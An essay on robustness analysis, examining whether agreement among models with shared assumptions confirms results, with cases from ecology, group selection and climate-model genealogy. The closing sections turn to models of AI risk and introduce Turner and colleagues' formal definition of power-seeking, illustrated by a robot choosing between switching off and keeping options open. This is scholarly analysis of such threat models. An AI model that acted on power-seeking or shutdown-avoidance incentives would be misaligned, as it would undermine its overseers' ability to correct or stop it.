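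Fitelson also suggests that the two equations above are enough to make evidence independent in his sense. Harris knows of no proof of this in Fitelson's paper, and whether it is true depends on how we measure support. The suggestion holds if we measure support by the change in odds, because each bathroom scale multiplies the odds that she weighs 300 pounds by 90, whether she steps on it first or second. It fails if we measure support in percentage points, because a scale adds about 47 points on its own but about 51 after another scale. Two scales provide more support than one on either measure, so it matters more whether models satisfy the equations at all.

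### Why models fail the condition

Harris first takes H to be the claim that the result is true of the target. A farmer might know from experience that pesticides favour prey over predators, without knowing why. She would have no particular reason to expect this effect in a model whose core assumption is that predators and prey are negatively coupled. If she then learns that Volterra's model, which has this core, yields the effect, she should be much more confident that another model with the same core will too, because the core may be what produced it. The two models' results are therefore not independent given H.

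Scales are different because everyone knows in advance that they measure weight. If Harris already knew she weighed 200 pounds, a correct reading from one scale would not change what she expected from the next.

This objection applies whenever the models have a core in common, as they always do in robustness analysis, even if they share no falsehood. Schupbach had objected in 2018 that models with shared idealisations are not independent if the result is false, since discovering that one is unreliable makes it more likely that the others are too. Harris thinks her objection is stronger because it applies however few idealisations the models share. Lehtinen has since called her argument cogent, although he denies that robustness needs an independence condition of this kind.

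Harris's objection is more general, but Schupbach's identifies the more harmful kind of dependence. Once the first model has yielded the result, the second adds support only if its agreement is more likely when H is true than when H is false. A link between the models that existed only when H was true would strengthen the evidence. If the link also exists when H is false, a wrong result can easily appear in several models. The link that Harris describes exists in both cases, because it concerns the mathematics. Even if the farmer knew that pesticides did *not* favour prey, Volterra's result would still make her expect the same result from the next model with that core.

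Robustness analysis aims to support the robust theorem, so Harris next tries the condition with H as the claim that the result causally depends on the core in the real world. This version of H looks more promising. If the farmer already knows that negative coupling causes the effect, she will expect both models to show it, and she learns little more about the core when the first one does.

But she may learn something about the auxiliaries. Volterra's model and Weisberg's version with limited prey growth both assume that each predator's catch is proportional to the number of prey. Even if she knows that the core causes the effect in nature, she may worry that this assumption will prevent the equations from showing it. If Volterra's model shows the effect, she can worry less that Weisberg's will fail to show it.

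When two models use different formulas for the predators' catch, finding the effect in one can make it less likely that the other will show it. Suppose the farmer is sure that exactly one of two formulas is adequate but has no idea which. She thinks that a model with the adequate formula has a 90 per cent chance of showing the effect, and a model with the other formula has a 50 per cent chance. Before anyone does the derivations, she should give each model a 70 per cent chance of showing it. If the first model shows the effect, its formula is more likely to be the adequate one, so the second model's formula is less likely to be. The chance that the second model will show the effect falls to about 64 per cent. The condition requires no change at all, so even this small drop violates it. There would be no drop if the adequacy of one formula had no bearing on the adequacy of the other.

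Harris also doubts that every robust theorem is a claim about the real world. If every model in a set assumes that predators can eat unlimited amounts of prey, the theorem is about predators that don't exist. Unlimited appetite is arguably a Galilean assumption, and in the 2010 argument, such assumptions stay fixed while the tractability assumptions change. Modellers therefore need to vary at least some of the Galilean assumptions too, as Weisberg did when he limited the predators' appetites.

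Agreement between models can still have value when the models aren't probabilistically independent. Bovens, Hartmann and Fitelson show that support from independent evidence accumulates under certain conditions, but they don't show that dependent evidence adds nothing. Schupbach proposes replacing independence with an account based on which rival explanations each new piece of evidence can eliminate.

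### Would a different kind of model help?

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) made a more practical complaint ten years before Harris. In *Buyer beware*, they argued that modellers exaggerate how independent their assumptions are, and concluded that robustness analysis is a way of discovering hypotheses, not of confirming them. They worry that modellers choose false assumptions to get the theorem they want, and that everyone in a field may use the same mathematical framework, which may itself produce the result.

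They also point out that two assumptions can lead to different predictions without being independent. Kuorikoski and colleagues had argued that their two formulas for what consumers want distort the model in different ways. That is a good reason to compare the formulas, but it doesn't show that their errors are unrelated.

In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) concede that one modeller's standard toolbox cannot provide independent evidence. They think a community of modellers does better, because people with different knowledge and skills will try different assumptions, and some have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile. They don't know whether journals prefer models that support important theorems, but they would bet on the opposite. That bet must be safer in some fields than in others. If most modellers in a field had the same training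 and expect the same conclusion, few of them will try hard to overturn it.

Kuorikoski and colleagues partly share the worry about a common framework, and they answer it with Weisberg and Reisman's simulation of individual predators and prey. Volterra's equations describe whole populations, so their simplifications concern totals and average rates. A simulation needs rules for how each animal behaves and a representation of the space they live in. Kuorikoski and colleagues conclude that practically all the tractability assumptions of the two kinds of model should be independent.

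The change of framework helps, because if the Volterra principle depended on treating a population as a smooth quantity, it should have disappeared when Weisberg and Reisman replaced that quantity with separate animals. Harris accepts that the independence condition may be plausible for models that differ this much, although she thinks rival ways of representing the same process could still be linked. She also points out that such cases are rare, because modellers usually change only some of their tractability assumptions and keep the rest.

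A change of framework will also fail to reveal some falsehoods. Weisberg and Reisman translated the variables and assumptions of the Lotka–Volterra model into rules for individuals, so the simulation isn't independent of the equations in origin. A false assumption about the animals can survive the translation. For example, if the equations leave out a third species that the predators also eat, a simulation of the same two species leaves it out as well. The new framework also has its own idealisations, and Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that it may have as many as the old one.

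## Can varied models confirm a result without being independent?

In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen granules moving about in water for no obvious reason. Possible causes included currents, evaporation and a sexual drive in the pollen. Early in the 20th century, Einstein proposed that water molecules were randomly colliding with the granules. Jean Perrin supported this by pointing to experiments that produced the same motion with other particles, liquids and ways of suspending them.

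These experiments don't meet the independence condition. Even someone who rejected Einstein's explanation would be more confident that a second sample of pollen would move after seeing the first one move. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) proposes instead that variety matters because a new experiment can rule out an explanation that earlier ones left open.

### Ruling out rival explanations

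*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) sets out Schupbach's conditions for a new result to support a target hypothesis. Scientists have already obtained the result in one or more ways, and both the target and a rival hypothesis would explain this. The two hypotheses compete, either because they can't both be true or because the target explains nothing further if the rival is true. Scientists then find a new method that should almost certainly give the same result if the target is true, and almost certainly not if the rival is true. They try the method and get the result.

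Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis H explains a result E by

[Pr(H | E) − Pr(H | not-E)] ÷ [Pr(H | E) + Pr(H | not-E)],

which runs from −1 to 1. The less surprising the result would be if H were true, the higher the score.

Suppose a scientist in Perrin's time thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that molecules cause Brownian motion, a 50 per cent chance that a drive in the pollen causes it, and a 30 per cent chance that currents do. Testing pollen from another plant would not change these probabilities, because she would expect it to move on any of the three explanations. If she tries particles of inorganic matter and they move too, she can rule out the drive. The probability of the molecular explanation then rises to 40 per cent and that of currents to 60 per cent. To decide between these two, she needs an experiment without currents.

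For models, the natural rival explanation is that an auxiliary assumption produces the result. Weisberg ruled out unlimited prey growth as the source of the Volterra principle when he limited that growth and still found that pesticide favoured the prey.

Lehtinen objects to the requirement that the new result be almost certain if the target is true. He argues that a modeller could be that sure only if she already thought the assumption she was changing was irrelevant, and then she would learn almost nothing. His objection seems too strong, because the near-certainty is conditional on the target being true. The scientist can be sure that inorganic particles will move *if* molecules cause the motion, while doubting that molecules cause it.

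But such certainty is seldom possible with models, because a new false assumption may hide a real effect of the core. Schupbach's conditions are therefore stricter than they need to be. A new result supports the target whenever the result is more likely if the target is true than if it is false. For example, if those chances are 80 and 30 per cent, the result raises the target's probability from 50 to about 73 per cent.

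### Two rooms of witnesses

Schupbach thinks his account works as well for models as for experiments. Harris accepts it for Brownian motion but doubts that it covers most models. Moving molecules would explain why pollen moves, but the truth of a result doesn't by itself explain why models yield it.

She concludes that the target must be a longer claim, that the result holds in the real world and that the models are adequate for finding out whether it does. Similarly, an event doesn't explain why a newspaper reported it unless the reporting was also reliable.

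Harris adds that the models must not be adequate merely by luck. A model might correctly predict the level of a drug in the blood even though it rests on the false assumption that the liver, rather than the kidneys, breaks the drug down. If nothing connects a model's success to how the world works, the two halves of the target are unrelated, and evidence for one needn't support the other. Similarly, a photograph of rocks on the Moon supports the combined claim that the Moon is rocky and that it will rain tomorrow, but it is not evidence that it will rain.

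This longer target creates a problem when the models contradict one another. The philosopher Eric Winsberg applied Schupbach's account to climate models, which typically divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide. Clouds are too small for these cells to represent, so modellers approximate their effects with formulas. Suppose two models use incompatible cloud formulas, but both give a climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide above 2°C. Winsberg takes this agreement as evidence that the first model's formula did not produce the result.

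Harris replies that if a scientist thinks at most one of the two models can be adequate, except by luck, she must reject the target hypothesis, which requires both to be adequate. If she instead thinks the difference between the formulas is irrelevant, she already expects the second model to agree, and there is no rival hypothesis for it to rule out.

Harris compares this with a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, so if two people agree, it can't be because they both saw it. In Room B, either everybody saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so questioning a second person adds no information. Harris argues that an investigator who doesn't know which room she is in is no better off, because Schupbach's conditions fail in both.

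That last step seems mistaken, because an investigator who is unsure which room she is in can take her target from one room and her rival from the other. Suppose she is equally likely to be in either room, each room holds five people, and there are ten equally likely suspects. In Room A, exactly one person saw the murder. In Room B, there is a one-in-five chance that everyone saw it. Anyone who didn't see it names a suspect at random, except that in Room B they all name the same one.

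The first person names suspect 1. The target hypothesis, that suspect 1 is guilty and both this person and the next are witnesses, now has a probability of 10 per cent. A rival explanation is that the investigator is in Room A and the first person guessed, in which case the second will probably name someone else. If the second person also names suspect 1, the probability of the target hypothesis rises to 18 per cent, much as Schupbach would expect.

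But the probability that suspect 1 is guilty rises only from 28 to about 30 per cent. The investigator has mostly learned that she is probably in Room B, where a second statement is no evidence of guilt. The small increase comes from the remaining chance that she is in Room A. Similarly, when two climate models agree, a scientist may learn that the choice of cloud formula doesn't matter without learning much about the climate. Harris is right to worry about what such models confirm, though her argument doesn't show that they can never meet Schupbach's conditions.

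### One unknown witness

Harris grants that agreement in Room A can confirm guilt. If the investigator knows that exactly one person saw the murder and that nobody is colluding, each person who names suspect 1 makes it more likely that the real witness is among those who did, and the investigator doesn't need to find out which of them it was. In the example with five people, the probability of guilt is 28 per cent after one statement and rises to 46, 64, 82 and 100 per cent as the others agree.

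Models could support a result in the same way if one of them were adequate and nobody knew which. But Harris points out that modellers would need some idea of what an adequate model could look like and how well their models cover the possibilities. If there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone in the room saw the murder, five matching statements raise the probability of guilt to just 55 per cent.

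Current models of AI risk seem unable to meet this condition, because nobody knows that the set contains an adequate model of advanced AI. If every model assumes an ideal agent, and trained systems differ from ideal agents in ways that matter, then none of the models is adequate. The modellers also read one another's work, so their models are not fully independent. They might do better to divide the possibilities as Levins suggested, for example into systems that plan toward a goal and systems that don't, and model each kind. One of the models would then be about the right kind of system, although it could still describe that system badly.

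### Small gains and high confidence

Harris objected in 2021 that models with a common core can't be independent, because deriving a result from one makes us expect it from the next. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts this point in reply and uses it to defend robustness analysis. It argues that we expect the result from the next model because we have become more confident that the core is responsible for it, which is the benefit robustness analysis should provide. On this view, a new model helps confirm the result if the modeller suspected that a false assumption was producing it and then derived it without that assumption.

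Lehtinen turns this idea into two rules. When modellers derive a result from a new combination of assumptions, they should become more confident that each of those assumptions is needed. When they derive the result without an earlier assumption, they should conclude that it isn't needed. For example, ecologists first derived the Volterra principle by assuming that prey can't hide from predators. Once they had derived it for prey that can hide, they could drop that assumption and put more trust in the core. Their trust should grow most if they had seriously suspected that the result depended on the assumption and were not yet confident in the core.

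The first rule applies to every assumption that the modellers keep, including false ones. For example, Krugman's result doesn't depend on his melting shipments, but the later model that replaced them still assumes, as his does, that transport costs rise with distance. That shared assumption is true, but if it were false and produced the result, the increase in confidence would be misplaced.

High confidence in a result therefore requires much more than a small gain in confidence does. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* calls the stricter standard Absolute Independence, which requires every assumption in the set of models to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant to the result. Demanding this for small gains would be absurd, because no successful test would then raise confidence until modellers had tested the last assumption.

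Even the stricter standard can fail if modellers test assumptions one at a time. A result may hold if either of two false assumptions is dropped but not if both are, and each would then count as irrelevant. To avoid this, modellers could treat "at least one of these two holds" as a separate assumption, but they would then have to test combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

Changing the auxiliaries also doesn't show that the core is needed. To show that, modellers must remove the core. Lehtinen gives the example of climate scientists who run their models without the increase in carbon dioxide. These runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C.

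Lehtinen's two rules provide no empirical support by themselves, but he thinks models can gain it indirectly. Climate models yield both past temperatures, which scientists have measured, and future temperatures, which nobody can measure yet. If several models show that both results depend on the same assumptions, the past measurements also support the forecast. But if somebody derived the past temperatures without those assumptions, the measurements would no longer support the forecast.

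### Models as instruments

Robustness among experiments is less controversial than robustness among models. In *The Unity of Robustness*, Dethier argues that both should follow the same rules. A radar gun may show that an object is falling at about 10 metres per second after one second, and a model of free fall may give the same speed. If we have good reason to trust both, either result should make us more confident about the real speed, because the rules of probability are the same for measurements and models.

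Let R₁ and R₂ be two reports that support a hypothesis H, from models or instruments. How strongly they support it together depends on

Pr(R₁ and R₂ | H) ÷ Pr(R₁ and R₂ | not-H).

Dethier splits this ratio into three factors. Two of them are this same ratio calculated for each report separately. The third compares the correlation between the reports if H is true with their correlation if H is false.

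Suppose the probability of H starts at 50 per cent, and each report has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if H is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. One report raises the probability of H to 75 per cent. If the reports are uncorrelated both when H is true and when it is false, a second raises it to 90 per cent. If the two models always agree, the second report leaves it at 75 per cent.

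Dethier argues that whether agreement between models confirms a result depends on the correlation between their reports, not on whether their assumptions are compatible. Some critics say that models are a special case because rival models contradict one another, so at most one can be right. But Newton's physics and general relativity contradict each other, and both give extremely accurate answers to a wide range of questions.

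It is harder to say where the probabilities should come from. A police officer can test a radar gun on a car whose speed she knows, and physicists have used the model of free fall successfully for centuries. When a model's target doesn't exist yet, modellers have no such record and can only guess how much more likely a report is if H is true than if H is false.

Dethier partly concedes this, agreeing that it is often very hard to judge how much another agreeing model adds, especially with complex climate models. He also points out that the more scientists know about something, the more ways they can find to measure it, but the harder it becomes to build different models that all fit the facts. Scientists therefore tend to compare many models when they know relatively little, and each model is then likely to provide only weak evidence. Dethier is probably right that the same formula applies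 to models and experiments, but it is of limited use when nobody can estimate the numbers it requires.

### When another agreeing model lowers confidence

Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, defend agreement as evidence even when the models are too simple to represent any particular real system. Their main example comes from finance, where extreme daily price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict and turbulent days tend to cluster. Standard models, in which all traders have the same rational expectations, don't explain these patterns well.

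Two very different models reproduce these patterns. One treats traders like particles in a fluid that switch between states, so a trader may buy and sell according to an asset's underlying value for a while and then follow trends. The other treats trading rules like genes. Each trader has 100 rules and replaces the unsuccessful ones through a process like natural selection. Neither analogy is meant literally, but in both models the traders differ from one another. Casini and Landes ask whether the models' agreement supports the hypothesis that such differences are necessary for the patterns.

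They use a network of probabilities that treats the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions as separate possible reasons for a model's success. If the auxiliaries are independent, each model with varied traders that reproduces the patterns raises the probability of the hypothesis, and each successful model with identical traders lowers it. Models designed to fit the patterns add almost nothing, because they would fit whether or not the hypothesis was true.

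Casini and Landes also prove that the auxiliaries don't have to be independent. Even if all the models share them, the probability of the hypothesis approaches 100 per cent as more models succeed. The proof requires each success to be evidence for the hypothesis whether or not the shared assumptions resemble reality. But this condition excludes the case that worries critics of robustness, in which a shared assumption produces the result by itself.

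Sometimes another agreeing model makes the hypothesis *less* likely. Suppose a student answers a very hard exam question correctly. Her teacher will probably think she knows the subject. If she answers twenty such questions perfectly, the teacher may suspect that she saw the answers beforehand.

Additional successful models can make a hypothesis less probable. Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared assumption makes every model reproduce the patterns whether or not the hypothesis is true. Otherwise, each model independently has a 30 per cent chance of reproducing them if the hypothesis is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. One success raises the hypothesis to 66 per cent. A second lowers it to 62 per cent, and a third to 55 per cent, because each makes it more likely that the shared assumption produced all the successes.

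Casini and Landes find that repeating a test with the same assumptions can confirm a result more strongly than varying the assumptions, because repetition also tests the assumptions. Lehtinen disagrees, arguing that a modeller who repeats a derivation learns nothing. They seem to have different kinds of repetition in mind. In one of Casini and Landes's cases, the modeller compares the same model with two stretches of market data, so the second comparison provides new evidence.

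Their models are evidence because they match recorded prices, which is also the main limitation of their defence. A model of an AI system that nobody has built yet has no such record to match, so its agreement with other models can't count as evidence in the same way.

### Tests for a set of models

These accounts suggest some practical tests for anyone who wants to rely on agreement among models:

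1. For each new model, name the rival explanation that it could rule out. If nobody took that rival seriously, the model adds little.
2. List the false assumptions that all the models share, including anything that two alternative formulas have in common.
3. Drop suspect assumptions together as well as one at a time.
4. Remove the core. If the result remains, something else is producing it.
5. Estimate how likely the models would be to agree if the result were false in the real world. This probability is high if modellers adjusted their assumptions until they got the result, or if one shared assumption could produce it alone.
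6. Give a reason, other than the agreement, for thinking that at least one of the models is adequate for the question.
7. Look for another result that depends on the same assumptions and that somebody has checked against observations.

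## How much does agreement add when the models share an assumption?

Agreement among models that share a false assumption can still provide some evidence for their conclusion, but only up to a limit, and adding more models of the same kind can't raise that limit. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Let H be the hypothesis that a result, R, holds in the real world. Suppose that every model yields R if H is true. If H is false, the models could still agree in two ways. With probability s, a false assumption that they all share makes every one of them yield R. Otherwise, each model yields R by chance with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that n models all yield R when H is false is then s + (1 − s)q^n, so their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

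1 ÷ [s + (1 − s)q^n].

As n grows, q^n shrinks toward zero, but s stays the same. The multiplier therefore can't exceed 1/s, however many models agree.

Suppose H starts at 30 per cent, s is 0.2 and q is 0.5. Three agreeing models raise the probability of H to 59 per cent and ten raise it to 68 per cent, but adding more models can't raise it much further. If there were no risk of a shared error, ten models would raise it to 99.8 per cent.

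| Number of agreeing models | Probability of H if s = 0 | Probability of H if s = 0.2 | Same, after one more model without the shared assumption agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 42% | 59% |
| 2 | 63% | 52% | 68% |
| 3 | 77% | 59% | 74% |
| 5 | 93% | 66% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 68% | 81% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 68% | approaches 81% |

The limit exists because further agreement rules out coincidence but not a shared error. Before anyone builds a model, there is a 14 per cent chance that H is false and the shared assumption will produce R anyway. After ten models agree, that chance rises to 32 per cent, and the chance of a coincidence is about 0.1 per cent. Similarly, someone who hears a rumour from ten friends can be sure they didn't all invent it separately, but they may all have heard it from the same neighbour.

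A model that doesn't share the assumption adds much more support than another that does. Suppose it also has a 50 per cent chance of yielding R if H is false. If it agrees with the others, the odds of H double, so the limit on the multiplier rises from 5 to 10 and the maximum probability rises to about 81 per cent. Two models with the shared assumption and one without it provide as much support as an unlimited number of models that all have it.

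Modellers can also raise the limit by finding evidence that the shared assumption is true, or that it has little effect on the result. If the evidence halves s from 0.2 to 0.1, the limit doubles to 10. This takes some knowledge of the target, but not a new model.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody can look up s or q, and the answer depends heavily on s. If s were 0.02 rather than 0.2, agreement among the same ten models would raise the probability of H to 95 per cent. A modeller who hasn't noticed a shared assumption will probably set s too low, and will then be most overconfident when all the models agree.

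The calculation also assumes that models are certain to yield R if H is true, but a false auxiliary assumption can hide a real effect. Suppose instead that each model has a 90 per cent chance of yielding R when H is true, unless the shared assumption forces the result. The probability of H then peaks at about 56 per cent with five agreeing models and falls to about 51 per cent with ten, which is the decline that Casini and Landes warned about.

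Real models also usually share some assumptions but not others. Two of them may have one false assumption in common, and a third may share a different one with each, so a single number for s is crude. And the calculation includes only the models that people know about. If modellers abandoned several others because they didn't yield R, the agreement among the rest is weaker evidence than it seems.

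### Twelve models of group selection

Biologists have made this mistake with real models. Natural selection usually works through differences between individuals, but it can also work through differences between groups, which is called group selection. For example, groups whose members breed with restraint might last longer, or start more new groups, than groups that exhaust their food. After the biologist George Williams attacked the idea in 1966, most leading theorists doubted that group selection mattered much.

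Mathematical models seemed to support skeptics of group selection. In 1978, the biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve such models. All of them allowed group selection to happen, but nearly all implied that it would be important only under extreme conditions that should seldom occur in nature.

Wade found five assumptions that were common among the models. Each model made at least three of them, and five models made them all. Each assumption was biologically unrealistic and, on its own, made group selection look weaker. The agreement had looked like the kind Levins recommended because, as Wimsatt recounts, most of the simplifying assumptions differed from one model to the next, and the modellers included both supporters and critics of group selection.

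One assumption was that a single gene controls the trait under selection. Another was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction have a far greater effect on selection. A third was that the colonists of a vacant habitat are drawn at random from a common pool to which every group contributes. According to Slatkin and Wade, who published an alternative in 1978, all previous models of group selection had used this "migrant pool".

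Mixing matters so much because group selection depends on differences between groups. Suppose half the groups are 80 per cent cooperators and the other half are 20 per cent, and the cooperative groups send out twice as many colonists. The mixed pool then contains 60 per cent cooperators, and every new group starts at about that level. Cooperators have increased from 50 per cent overall, but almost no differences remain between groups for selection to act on.

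Now suppose that the colonists of each new group all come from one old group. Two-thirds of the new groups start at 80 per cent and one-third at 20 per cent. The average is again 60 per cent, but the groups still differ, so another round of the same selection raises the average to 68 per cent. Slatkin and Wade called this way of founding groups a "propagule pool" and found that it made group selection much more effective.

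Wimsatt compares the migrant pool to blending inheritance, the old idea that children are always midway between their parents. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that blending would use up the variation that selection needs. Biologists had long since rejected blending for individuals, but their models of groups contained a very similar assumption.

### How the error came to light

The agreement among the models gave no sign that anything was wrong. Wade looked closely at their assumptions only after his own experiments had contradicted the models. In the laboratory, he bred flour beetles from whole groups, favouring large populations in some cases and small ones in others. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged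 20. Wimsatt adds that group selection could overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction under a wide range of conditions.

These experiments don't show how often group selection happens in nature, because Wade chose which groups would reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) reports that later laboratory, field and breeding studies found group selection extremely effective at producing evolutionary change, but its role in natural settings remains controversial. The models' conclusion could therefore still be right about many wild populations, but Wade's review removed most of the support it had seemed to get from twelve models agreeing.

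The review also had a constructive effect. In *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, Lloyd (2005) credits it with prompting a wave of new theoretical and experimental work on selection above the level of the individual.

Dropping one assumption at a time would probably not have revealed the problem, because a model could omit two of the five and still produce the usual result from the other three.

Having a variety of modellers, which Kuorikoski and colleagues trust to some extent, didn't help much either, because supporters of group selection had made the same unfavourable assumptions as its critics. Wimsatt thinks this happened because biologists shared a habit of seeing a group as a collection of individuals, or even of genes, and of oversimplifying those individuals' surroundings. He argues that such shortcuts fail in systematic ways, so people who use the same shortcut will tend to make the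 same error even if they never meet.

### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists have gone further than biologists in measuring how much their models overlap. A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, usually together with the oceans, land and ice. Research centres around the world submit their simulations to a shared archive, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Scientists often average the results and treat the spread between models as a guide to the uncertainty.

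That would be reasonable if the models were separate attempts to describe the climate, but many are related. Centres borrow code from one another, and some submit several versions of one model. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how similar their simulated temperatures or rainfall were. The groups often matched the models' known histories. Models from the same institution resembled one another, as did models with the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model.

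A follow-up, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013), found that the next generation of climate models agreed better with observations and no longer included the poorest models. But most of the new models were closely tied to their predecessors, and some had exchanged ideas and code with others. So when a new generation confirms the last one's results, part of the agreement is inherited. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) similarly warned against treating 61 models in the archive as 61 independent estimates.

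### How many models are there really?

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to measure the overlap. They took 24 models from the archive's third phase and compared their simulations with observations from 1979 to 1999, using 35 quantities such as temperature, cloud cover, rainfall and wind. They subtracted the observed value from the simulated one at each point on a grid, then divided the difference by how much the observed value usually varies there. This gave them a map of each model's errors for each quantity.

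These maps were very similar, though they should have little in common if the models were independent. For precipitation from December to February, the correlation between a model's map and the average map ranged from 0.52 for the least typical model to 0.81 for the most typical.

Pennell and Reichler then calculated an effective number of models. It equals the actual number, M, if all the error maps are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are all identical. One of their two methods is equivalent to the formula

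effective number = M² ÷ (sum of all r²),

where r is the correlation between two models' error maps, and the sum covers every entry in the table of correlations, including each model's correlation of 1 with itself. If the maps of ten models all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the ten count as about three. Even an unlimited number of such models would count as only four, so here too there is a limit that more models of the same kind can't raise.

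Before applying the formula, they removed the part of each map that matched the average error, to look for similarities beyond the faults common to all the models. Even then, the 24 models counted as only 7.5 independent models over the northern hemisphere by this method and 9 by the other. The figure was about two higher in the tropics, and it ranged from roughly 3 to 15 depending on the quantity. Twelve models contained about 75 per cent of the information in all 24. Adding a 25th would increase the information by 1 to 1.5 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent if the models were independent.

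When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in, the formula gave only three or four effective models. This lower figure seems more relevant for judging robustness, because agreement can't reveal an error that every model makes. The figure may slightly overstate the problem, though, since any mistake in the observations would also appear in every model's error map.

If 24 forecasts are independent and equally good, the random error in their average is about a fifth of the error in a single forecast. If an overlap of this size means they count as only eight independent ones, it is about a third. Someone who treats all 24 as independent will then report a margin of error that is too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

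Shared code explains little of the similarity between the models' errors. Nine pairs of models had significantly similar errors, and each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But removing one model from each of six of these pairs raised the effective number by less than 10 per cent. Most of the similarity must therefore have a more widespread cause. Pennell and Reichler suggest that modellers everywhere use similar grid sizes, numerical methods and approximations for processes too small to simulate. Checking only who wrote each model would miss most of the similarity.

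### Counting families instead of models

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in the last three phases of the archive, and sorted them into 14 families. Few models have public source code, so they worked largely from publications and modelling centres' websites. The three largest families supplied 50 per cent of the model runs in the third phase, 52 per cent in the fifth and about 70 per cent in the sixth.

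Families seem to grow large partly because their code is easy to obtain. The two largest descend from an American model with public code and a European one that many centres are licensed to use. A model that only its own centre can use may be just as good but count for much less in a simple average.

Kuma and colleagues tested whether this affects estimates of climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the world eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The simple average rose from 3.30°C in the fifth phase to 3.78°C in the sixth, which could suggest that newer research supports a higher estimate. They then gave each original ancestor model equal weight and divided that weight among its descendants. For example, if eight related models give 4°C and two models from another family give 3°C, the simple average is 3.8°C, but weighting the families equally gives 3.5°C. Weighting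 by ancestry reduced the difference between the two phases from 0.47°C to 0.06°C.

Much of the apparent increase may therefore have come from which models happened to have many relatives. But the weighting widened the gap between the phases in how strongly doubled carbon dioxide disturbs the Earth's energy balance, from 0.11 to 0.19 watts per square metre.

Related models don't always agree, either. In the sixth phase, every model in the British HadAM family was more sensitive than average, but the two largest families were spread widely on both sides of the average. Common ancestry is a reason to look for a shared error, but it doesn't show that ten related models provide only as much evidence as one. Centres may also copy code because it is good, and giving it less weight would then discard useful information.

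### Why past data help

Similar results alone don't show whether models are accurate or share an error. Kuma and colleagues point out that two climate models may give similar answers because they share code or because both are close to the truth. Pennell and Reichler could partly separate these explanations by comparing the models' errors. If two models overestimate rainfall in the same places, accuracy can't explain their agreement there.

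They could do this because the climate already exists and people have measured it for a long time. Modellers can simulate the past few decades and compare the results with temperature records, rain gauges and satellite measurements. MetLink's (2020) explainer on testing climate models compares simulated and observed maps of temperature and precipitation across three generations of models. It also notes that no single model is clearly the best overall, which is one reason to keep using many.

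Researchers can also use past data to test whether correcting for overlap improves the models' combined estimates. The review *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) covers weighting models, selecting a subset of them, and testing these choices on data not used to make them. Kuma and colleagues cite one comparison in which weighting models by accuracy improved the average but worsened the uncertainty estimate, while weighting by independence improved both.

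But a good match with the past doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Several studies have found little connection between how well a model reproduces today's average climate and how well it reproduces trends. Modellers also adjust their models to fit known records, so errors that cancel out in the past may not cancel out in a warmer world. A model with more realistic physics can look worse if its makers adjusted it less. Partly because of such problems, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change stopped relying on a simple average of models to estimate climate sensitivity in its sixth assessment and instead combined several kinds of evidence.

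People who study models of future AI systems have no past errors to compare, but they can still do what Wade did and ask whether each recurring assumption is likely to be true of the target and in which direction it pushes the result. Wade had to know a good deal about real populations to recognise that the five common assumptions were false, and anyone who tries this for AI needs similar knowledge of how trained systems behave.

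## Do models of power-seeking agree for independent reasons?

The best-known formal results on power-seeking use a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function gives every state a number. Later rewards are discounted at a rate γ, between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an agent following an optimal policy collects the largest possible total of discounted rewards.

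Suppose an office robot can either switch itself off permanently or go into a corridor. From the corridor it can enter the library, the kitchen or the workshop, where it must stay forever. The robot is still on in three of the four possible endings. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, its choice depends almost entirely on the ending, because it collects the reward of its final state repeatedly. If γ is 0, it compares only the rewards of the off state and the corridor, so the number of rooms beyond the corridor doesn't affect its choice.

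Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, s, as the reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions:

power of s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward of the state itself, and V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect from s onward. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in that state and can't change its reward. The fraction turns a total over time into an average per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

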